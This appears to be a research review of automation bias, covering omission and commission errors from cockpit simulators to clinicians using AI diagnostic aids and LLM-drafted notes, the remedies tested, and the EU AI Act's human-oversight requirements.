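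Stein writes that direct evidence on automation bias in AI-assisted nuclear review "remains limited", because few regulators have used such tools on a large scale. The paper's abstract refers to evidence from "nuclear contexts", but the studies and accidents it reviews come from medicine, aviation and the Patriot missile system. Its warning is a reasonable prediction from those fields, but nobody has yet measured the problem in nuclear reviewers.

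Safety review differs from most situations in which researchers have studied automation bias. A technical review can last for months, several people may examine the same document, and reviewers have to justify their conclusions in writing. This gives them more chances to catch a mistake. But Stein argues that slow work has its own risks, because reviewers may gradually check less, lose the skill to do the work without AI, or assume that a colleague has already checked. A written justification also offers little protection if the reviewer copied it from the AI.

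Existing guidance covers some of these problems in power plants. The NRC's NUREG-0711 calls for a justification of which tasks to automate and evidence that operators can take over if the automation fails. NUREG-0700, also from the NRC, gives guidance on displays, which Stein thinks could help reviewers see how uncertain an AI's answer is. The International Atomic Energy Agency published guidance on AI in the nuclear industry in 2025. Stein complains that regulators use human-factors guidance to judge other organisations' automation but have not applied it to their own reviews.

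One of Stein's proposals would also help provide the missing evidence. Regulators could insert errors into AI-assisted reviews, without telling the reviewers which cases they had altered, and record how many errors the reviewers caught. If the AI failed to flag some problems and gave wrong findings on others, the results could separate omission errors from commission errors. Giving the same documents to reviewers without AI would show how many problems they would have missed anyway.

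## Which measures reduce omission and commission errors?

Most remedies that researchers have tested reduce only one type of error or neither. Teaching students about automation bias reduced only their commission errors, while letting students experience an aid's silent failures reduced only their omission errors. Accountability reduced both types in one experiment with students but had no significant effect on airline pilots.

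### A second person, training and prompts

The most obvious remedy is to have a second person watch too. Skitka tested this in W/PANES with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the gauges and map while solving 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. As in her earlier experiment, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

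Pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as students working alone. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, or 31 per cent, across the whole experiment. If two people each miss 31 per cent of events independently, both will miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. A co-pilot who watched as carefully as the pilot should therefore have greatly reduced omission errors. Perhaps the co-pilots were too busy with their sums, or each student relied on the other to watch, which would fit the research on social loafing.

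Skitka also compared three kinds of training. She told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they had to. The third group also had to check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Commission errors out of six |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
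| Told they must check, and taught about the two errors | 2.59 |

Students who learned about the errors made about a third fewer commission errors than those with ordinary training, but they still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives. Training about the errors had no significant effect on omission errors, even though it included advice to keep watching when the aid was silent.

It is less clear that the lesson about errors caused the improvement. The third group not only received the lesson but also had to check every directive, so it differed from the first group in two ways. Comparing it with the second group isolates the effect of the lesson, and that gap is smaller. Skitka reports that this gap was also statistically significant, but her averages and standard deviations, with 32 single students or pairs in each group, suggest that it could easily be due to chance. She gives a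 test result of 12.80 for the effect of training, but the same figures yield about 3.8, so there may be a misprint. The evidence for a difference between the first and third groups is stronger.

Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. This had no significant effect on either type of error. The prompt appeared beside right and wrong directives alike, so it did not show which ones needed checking. It also could not appear when the aid missed an event, because there was no directive to put it beside.

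In a 1998 conference abstract that apparently covers the same students, the research group wrote that training had reduced omission errors. But Skitka's report, which gives the averages, shows that it reduced commission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick confirmed the effect on commission errors in their 2000 journal article on the experiment. The most likely explanation is that someone confused the two terms when writing the abstract, though the abstract could also describe a preliminary analysis.

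In a 2001 study of 48 airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues did not find the improvement seen in students. Neither a second crew member nor training about automation bias made a difference. Pilots may have firmer habits that a short lesson is less likely to change. But 48 pilots are too few to rule out a benefit, because the effect of training on students was only just detectable with twice as many single students and pairs.

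Skitka describes a study of pilots that ran alongside hers and included only two-person crews. If this was the study published in 2001, any comparison with solo pilots would have to use pilots from other research. That would be weaker evidence than comparing pilots randomly assigned to fly alone or in a crew.

### Accountability

In the 1998 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues had reported the same pattern among students and pilots in 1996.

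This pattern does not show that feeling accountable made pilots check more. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. Pilots who remember checking the instruments may also conclude afterwards that they had felt accountable. The researchers looked for the pattern only after the planned comparison had found nothing, and the more ways researchers divide a small group, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance.

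Random assignment avoids these problems because it spreads conscientious people across the groups. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used it with 181 students in another experiment published in 2000. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their responses, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable.

This is the best evidence that a single measure can reduce both types of error. The result is plausible because students who expect questions about their accuracy have a reason to watch the gauges throughout the flight, including when the aid is silent. Students who expected questions about something else, such as their joystick use, might have watched the gauges less.

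Assigned accountability helped students but not pilots, perhaps because airline pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes and a researcher's instruction adds little. A student in a laboratory normally has nothing to answer for. The study of pilots was also much smaller, with 25 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Another experiment with students had a similar result to the one from 2000. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but only if they were not held accountable. These errors include both attacking a friend and failing to identify an enemy, so the result doesn't show which type of automation bias accountability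 reduced.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out two gaps in this research. In earlier experiments, a researcher acting as an authority figure was in the room, but supervisors usually aren't. And nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

Wilkins tested the first of these with 40 people who played a simulation game alongside an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources with the partner and got different scores, so accountability may affect behavior even when nobody is watching. But Wilkins did not measure omission or commission errors, and the second group had an unusual reason not to try because they thought their results would not be used.

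Reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough. Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, an obligation set in advance, from accountability, a readiness to explain oneself to others. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which researchers stressed to people using an AI tool that the final decision was theirs. This did not help, but showing them ratings of each candidate on several factors, instead of a single overall score, did. Separate ratings are easier to check against a candidate's application than a single score.

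### Seeing the aid fail

The researchers had told almost all the participants in these experiments that the aid could be wrong. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing a failure works better than being warned about one. The experiment used the simulated life-support system in which an aid raises an alarm and diagnoses each fault.

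All the students in the experiment were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group. For the other group it missed two, and the experimenter's feedback made sure the students knew about both misses. Both groups then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

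| Share of students making the error | Warned only | Had experienced misses |
|---|---|---|
| Omission error at the first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Omission error at the second miss | 22% | 18% |

The experiment was small, as the percentages fit about eight of 10 students in the first group and two of 11 in the second. Still, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The students who had experienced misses also opened more readings while the aid reported no problem, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

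The gap closed at the second miss because the students who had only been warned improved after they had experienced a miss themselves, not because the benefit of training wore off. In a real plant, learning this way would mean first letting a real fault go unnoticed, so it is better to have the experience in a simulator.

Experiencing misses did not reduce commission errors. About 74 per cent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, and the proportion was nearly the same in both groups. The students seem to have treated the alarm and the diagnosis as separate functions and lost confidence only in the one that had failed.

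Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who were given wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more while the aid was silent. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, found that an early wrong diagnosis also reduced commission errors. In their experiment with 88 students, two of the 44 who had already seen a wrong diagnosis followed a later wrong one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

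The 2010 experiment also suggests that the effect on checking lasts for at least two hours. Among the students who worked with the aid longest, those who had seen it fail opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify its later diagnoses, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others. The difference did not shrink noticeably during the session. None of these experiments tested participants again a month later.

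Training with failures could also make people distrust an aid more than it deserves, for example if it misses two faults out of ten in training but only one in 1,000 at work. They might then ignore correct warnings, which is called disuse. Trainers could reduce this risk by telling people how often the real aid fails, though students in these experiments learned little from being told.

### Showing how confident the aid is

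People could also check more selectively if they knew when the aid was likely to be wrong. Knowing that an aid is 90 per cent reliable overall is little help in deciding whether to believe a particular message. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that continually showed an aid's confidence in its own performance.

The aid, a neural network (a program that learns from examples), helped pilots detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its current confidence. Those who saw its confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response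 did not work.

Pilots who have followed wrong advice about ice can still recover if they recognise the mistake in time and reverse their response. A remedy can therefore prevent harm from a commission error without preventing the error. McGuirl and Sarter's abstract gives no figures for the reduction in stalls, and not every stall is a commission error, so the result doesn't show how many errors were avoided.

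The display's value also depends on whether the aid's confidence matches its accuracy. If an aid is 99 per cent confident when it is wrong, showing that figure will make people less likely to check. To reduce omission errors, a display would have to show when the aid has low confidence that no warning is needed, for example by marking a sensor's data as poor. People may still overlook such a mark, as the supervisor at the Beznau nuclear plant apparently did.

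### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing, a newer group of remedies, makes it harder to accept advice automatically. Usually, people must record their own judgment before they see the aid's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which such methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's advice did, at least when people made single decisions.

Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* also describes a test in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", meaning those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. This limits the method's usefulness, because these people are presumably among the most likely to accept advice without checking.

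*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a procedure for accountants who use AI, warns that compulsory verification can use up scarce time, become a formality or strengthen a person's attachment to a mistaken first view. An accountant who has written down the wrong answer may defend it against correct advice. The paper does not test these risks, but students in W/PANES who had to verify every directive still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

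Researchers also use first judgments to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes a proposal by Goddard and colleagues to count the cases in which someone makes a correct judgment and then abandons it for a wrong recommendation. Such a switch is strong evidence that the advice caused the error. However, if committing to a judgment first makes people less likely to follow bad advice, the count will be lower than it would be in ordinary work, where many people see the advice straight away. The count also leaves out people who would have had no opinion of their own.

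In principle, deciding first could reduce omission errors too. A clinician who examines a whole X-ray before the software marks it may find a tumour that the software misses. This works because the clinician has an image to examine at a definite time. Deciding first is much harder for a pilot or reactor operator, who may wait hours for a fault that never happens.

Designers can also make it easier to check and correct an aid's advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Making corrections easier should therefore prevent some commission errors, although it can't help people who haven't noticed the error.

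### Checking a directive and noticing a silent failure

The experiments that measured the two errors directly suggest that they need different remedies.

| Measure | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| A second person | No effect found | No effect found |
| A "Verify" prompt (students) | No effect found | No effect found |
| Teaching students about the errors | No effect found | Fewer |
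| Teaching pilots about the errors | No effect found | No effect found |
| Assigned accountability (students) | Fewer | Fewer |
| Assigned accountability (pilots) | No effect found | No effect found |
| Experiencing the aid's misses (students) | Fewer at the first miss | No effect found |
| Experiencing a wrong diagnosis (students) | Not measured | Fewer |

When an automated aid gives a wrong directive, people have a chance to check it against something specific. If a message reports an engine fire, for example, the pilot can look at the engine temperature. Teaching people about commission errors, showing them a wrong diagnosis and displaying the aid's confidence can all influence how they respond to the directive.

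When an aid misses a fault, the person gets no alert and will catch the fault only by checking the gauges regularly. Accountability and experience of the aid's misses are the two measures that have reduced omission errors, probably because they encourage regular checking. This takes effort. If the students who had experienced misses kept opening about five more readings a minute for all 100 minutes, they made nearly 500 extra checks in a session where the aid missed two faults.

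## Do the same errors occur when the advice comes from AI?

People follow wrong advice from AI systems, much as pilots and students followed wrong directives from older aids. There is less evidence about omission errors because few experiments with AI have measured what people miss when the AI leaves something out. Yet when researchers first extended the idea of automation bias from cockpits to breast screening, they found omission errors.

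### From cockpits to breast screening

A group at City University in London approached the subject through reliability engineering, which predicts how failures of separate components combine to make a system fail. They treated a clinician and the software that marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays as two components of one system. In an earlier British trial with 50 clinicians, the software's marks had made no significant difference, on average, to how many cancers the clinicians detected or how many false alarms they raised. But the software had missed too few cancers in that trial to show how clinicians respond when it fails.

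In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The software had correctly marked ten of the cancers, marked only the wrong areas in 11, and marked nothing in the other nine. Twenty clinicians examined the cases with the marks. They detected so few cancers that the researchers then showed the same cases without the marks to 19 other clinicians, to find out whether the cases were difficult.

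| Share of patients recalled for more tests | With the software | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 8% | 13% |
| No cancer, no marks | 6% | 12% |

The third row shows the rise in omission errors, but commission errors did not rise with them. Clinicians who saw false marks recalled fewer healthy patients than clinicians who did not, even though false marks should have led to needless recalls.

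The researchers could not assign clinicians to the two groups at random, because they only decided to recruit the second group after seeing the first group's results. Clinicians with the software recalled fewer patients of every kind, so they may have needed stronger evidence before recalling anyone. Under the standard model of signal detection, the extra strictness in the other four rows would have reduced recalls of unmarked cancers from 46 per cent to roughly 33 per cent, which is about half of the drop. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays, but when these are excluded, clinicians with the software still recalled only 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54 per cent for those without it.

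All 20 clinicians in the first group had used the software in the earlier trial, where it left only one or two cancers unmarked in each set of 60 cases, so they had good reason to find an unmarked X-ray reassuring. Nobody told them that the software would do much worse this time. Of the ten who later answered a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when an aid gets worse without warning than of how many cancers clinicians miss in ordinary screening.

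Newer software can also rate how suspicious an image looks. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

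### Language models advising doctors

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did include consultations without AI advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In randomly chosen consultations, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it produced suggestions but did not show them to the doctor.

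The hidden suggestions provide a baseline for commission errors, which the W/PANES experiments lacked. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8 per cent of consultations if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8 per cent if it was hidden. Most of the matches would probably have happened without the doctor seeing the suggestion, since a case that misleads the assistant can mislead a doctor too. The difference of 17 percentage points suggests automation bias, but a gap this large would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

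Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 per cent without it. But doctors were not allowed to look anything up elsewhere, which probably made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a real clinic. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

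*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training about AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group's recommendations were unaltered, while researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the other group's six. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

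Physicians given unaltered advice made the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those given partly flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases that the researchers left alone, the second group was right about 62 per cent of the time on the other three. The trial doesn't show whether these physicians would have done better with no advice, because the comparison group also had ChatGPT. The summary doesn't report how often physicians accepted the planted errors, or give a separate figure for omissions.

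Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI drafts of replies to 18 patients' messages. The researchers planted factual errors or harmful omissions in four of the drafts, according to PcMED Project's summary of the experiment, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. They sent 35 to 45 per cent of the flawed drafts unedited, according to epocrates. Ninety per cent of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy.

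Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that physicians in a planted-error study by Biro, apparently this one, caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The study had only four flawed drafts, so that comparison can't be very precise. The summary also doesn't describe a comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, and they might have left out some of the same information.

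*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a small audit, reports six omissions in 50 notes drafted by a language model. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same six cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. Blaming the AI for all of these gaps would therefore exaggerate its effect, and the omitted details were probably not very important. One AI draft also recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this entry, and the least experienced one left it in.

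GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes. That should reduce the number of errors that reach a doctor, but doctors won't necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain. They may check less when the advice is nearly always right, as with older aids.

### Most studies measure only commission errors

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments in medicine, finance, national security, public administration and hiring, with 19,774 participants. Researchers most often measured automation bias by how frequently people agreed with a wrong recommendation, which is a commission error. That measure can't show how often people overlook something the AI failed to mention.

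Two of the reviewed experiments suggest that findings about one error may not apply to the other. Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing targets that an AI system had missed than noticing its false alarms. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, less experienced radiologists more often accepted ratings that were too high, which the review counts as commission errors. Omission errors were about equally common at every level of experience. (A rating that is too low is still a message, so accepting it is closer to believing an "all systems are fine" display than to missing a fault during silence.)

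Some researchers have found little or no automation bias with AI. Romeo and Conti describe three such studies, including one with 124 police officers, in which people tended to follow advice that agreed with what they already thought. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, participants rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A measure designed only to make people more sceptical could therefore do harm, although commission errors can too.

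Whether a study finds automation bias also seems to depend on its participants and tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Many participants in the other nine were paid online workers who judged matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and had little reason to check carefully. When studies did find a bias in experts doing realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker.

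*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* is one of the few studies of a language model in real clinics. It compared the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not, and a statistical classifier could barely distinguish them. If physicians had copied the chatbot's conclusions wholesale, their notes would probably have looked different. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians, so the result is little evidence of what physicians do when the chatbot is wrong.

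### Expertise, checking and explanations

Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. In one experiment they reviewed, 210 nurses and physicians assessed wounds with an AI system, and those trained in wound care were less likely to accept its wrong advice. Expertise gave only limited protection in another experiment, in which 30 physicians read heart traces with the help of automated diagnoses. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85 to 42 per cent among those specialising in cardiology, and from 86 to 27 per cent among the others.

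Knowing about AI is different from knowing about wounds or hearts, and knowing only a little about AI may not help. In an experiment in which 9,000 people classified aircraft, those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to relying on it appropriately. The review attributes this to overconfidence among people who know a little, but the pattern could also arise because people who like AI are more inclined to read about it.

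The effort people put into checking AI advice seems to matter. In a hiring experiment with 93 participants, those who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Participants checked more when researchers told them the system could make errors.

Explanations of an AI system's advice give people something to examine, but they have often failed to prevent these errors. In one of the reviewed experiments, radiologists saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. In a separate study of deliberately biased AI, clinicians were 61.7 per cent accurate without explanations and 63.9 per cent accurate with them. The difference was not statistically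 significant, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

An explanation can repeat the error in the advice because both come from the same system. If an AI system mistakes a harmless shadow for a tumour, its heatmap will highlight the shadow. Explanations can also be long enough to overload people, or so short that they hide the mistake. Some people may assume the system is competent simply because it gives an explanation.

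Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. In one experiment with mazes, they reduced overreliance under some conditions, particularly when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. Tracing a proposed path through a maze is much quicker than solving the maze, and a path that goes through a wall is plainly wrong. Readers have no similarly obvious way to check a paragraph arguing for a diagnosis.

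### Why results can improve while AI causes errors

A large Swedish trial provides strong evidence that AI can help overall. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

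This result is compatible with automation bias. Suppose that 1,000 women have cancer, and that radiologists without AI detect 738 of the cancers. Now suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system flags 900 of the cancers and misses 100. With its help, radiologists detect 783 of the 900, up from 692, but only 22 of the 100 it missed, down from 46. The total rises to 805, so AI support helps many more women than it harms, even though 24 cancers go undetected because of it.

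The trial's overall figures don't show whether there were any such cancers. Finding them would require identifying the cancers the AI missed and comparing how often radiologists detected similar ones with and without it. Alberdi and colleagues warned in 2009 that breast-screening software could help, or have no effect, on average and still make particular readers worse on particular cases. In the early British trial, the software had no significant effect on average, but clinicians changed their decisions about the same patient about 28 per cent of the time between viewings with and without it. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because experts don't always make the same decision when they see a case twice.

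*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* shows the same mixture among 185 medical students. AI raised their average accuracy, but 65 students improved and 26 got worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so they could tell that it had affected their answers, but apparently not whether it had helped.

Reducing the errors AI causes is worthwhile even when its overall effect is good. In the invented example, radiologists would detect 829 cancers instead of 805 if they kept searching unmarked images as carefully as before.

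### When an AI writes the whole answer

Missed warnings are fairly easy to recognise in a warning system, because its designers have listed the faults it should report. A language model that summarises a consultation has to leave out most of what was said, so someone must decide which missing facts matter before counting omission errors.

In three published audits of AI-written clinical notes, omissions made up between 54 and 86 per cent of all errors. Grading the importance of medical details is difficult. When Fox and colleagues asked two AI models to do it, the models agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, though written grading rules improved their agreement considerably.

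*For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, explains that omissions may be difficult for clinicians to spot because they have to notice that something is missing, whereas a wrong statement is on the page. AI checkers have a similar difficulty. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether AI checkers scored the flawed note lower. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight checker designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

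The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. They could then ask specific questions, such as whether the note mentioned the patient's penicillin allergy, instead of asking whether anything was missing. Even so, the more sensitive of the two methods detected only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions. A pilot scanning a fixed set of gauges uses the same approach but doesn't need a new list for each flight.

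A written answer can also lead to both types of error at once. Suppose an AI system attributes a patient's breathlessness to anxiety and doesn't mention the blood clot causing it. A doctor who accepts this has followed a wrong diagnosis and missed a danger. As with the pilot who shuts down the wrong engine, it seems best to count this once, as a commission error.

Checking the advice also becomes harder, because there may be no equivalent of the engine gauge. A clinician can check an AI-written note against a recording of the consultation, but listening to it takes as long as the consultation did, which defeats the purpose of having AI write the note. Engineers who use AI to review nuclear safety documents face the same trade-off. People also often ask language models about subjects they know little about, so they can't easily judge the answers.

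A person's own judgment may not stay independent of the AI's advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which a chatbot's writing suggestions changed the opinions people expressed in their text and moved their own opinions towards those suggestions.

Other AI systems can help people check an AI's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations, as in the earlier trial. The other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. However, planted errors may be easier for other models to detect than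 the mistakes language models make naturally. Models trained on similar data could also share a mistake, like two displays that use the same broken sensor.

Someone who follows an answer they have no practical way to check, like the driver in thick fog, is not showing automation bias in the original sense. They need a better AI system or a usable source to check the answer against, because greater vigilance would help little.

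### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose between job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

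Article 14 also generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, if the match comes from a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. Separate checks might work better than joint ones. The pairs in Skitka's experiment watched the same gauges together and made as many errors as students working alone.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

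An objection to Article 14 is that people aware of automation bias may still show it. The physicians in Pakistan had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, and a lesson about automation bias had no measurable effect on airline pilots. But participants in the hiring experiment checked more after a warning about errors, so awareness may help when checking is easy. Romeo and Conti, citing legal research, write that the Act does not adequately address automation bias in decisions that people and AI make together.

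The effect of Article 14 depends largely on what counts as enabling people to remain aware. A provider might argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough, or might design a screen that makes the evidence against a recommendation easy to find. Providers could test which of these works by planting errors and counting how many of them users catch, but Article 14 does not require this.
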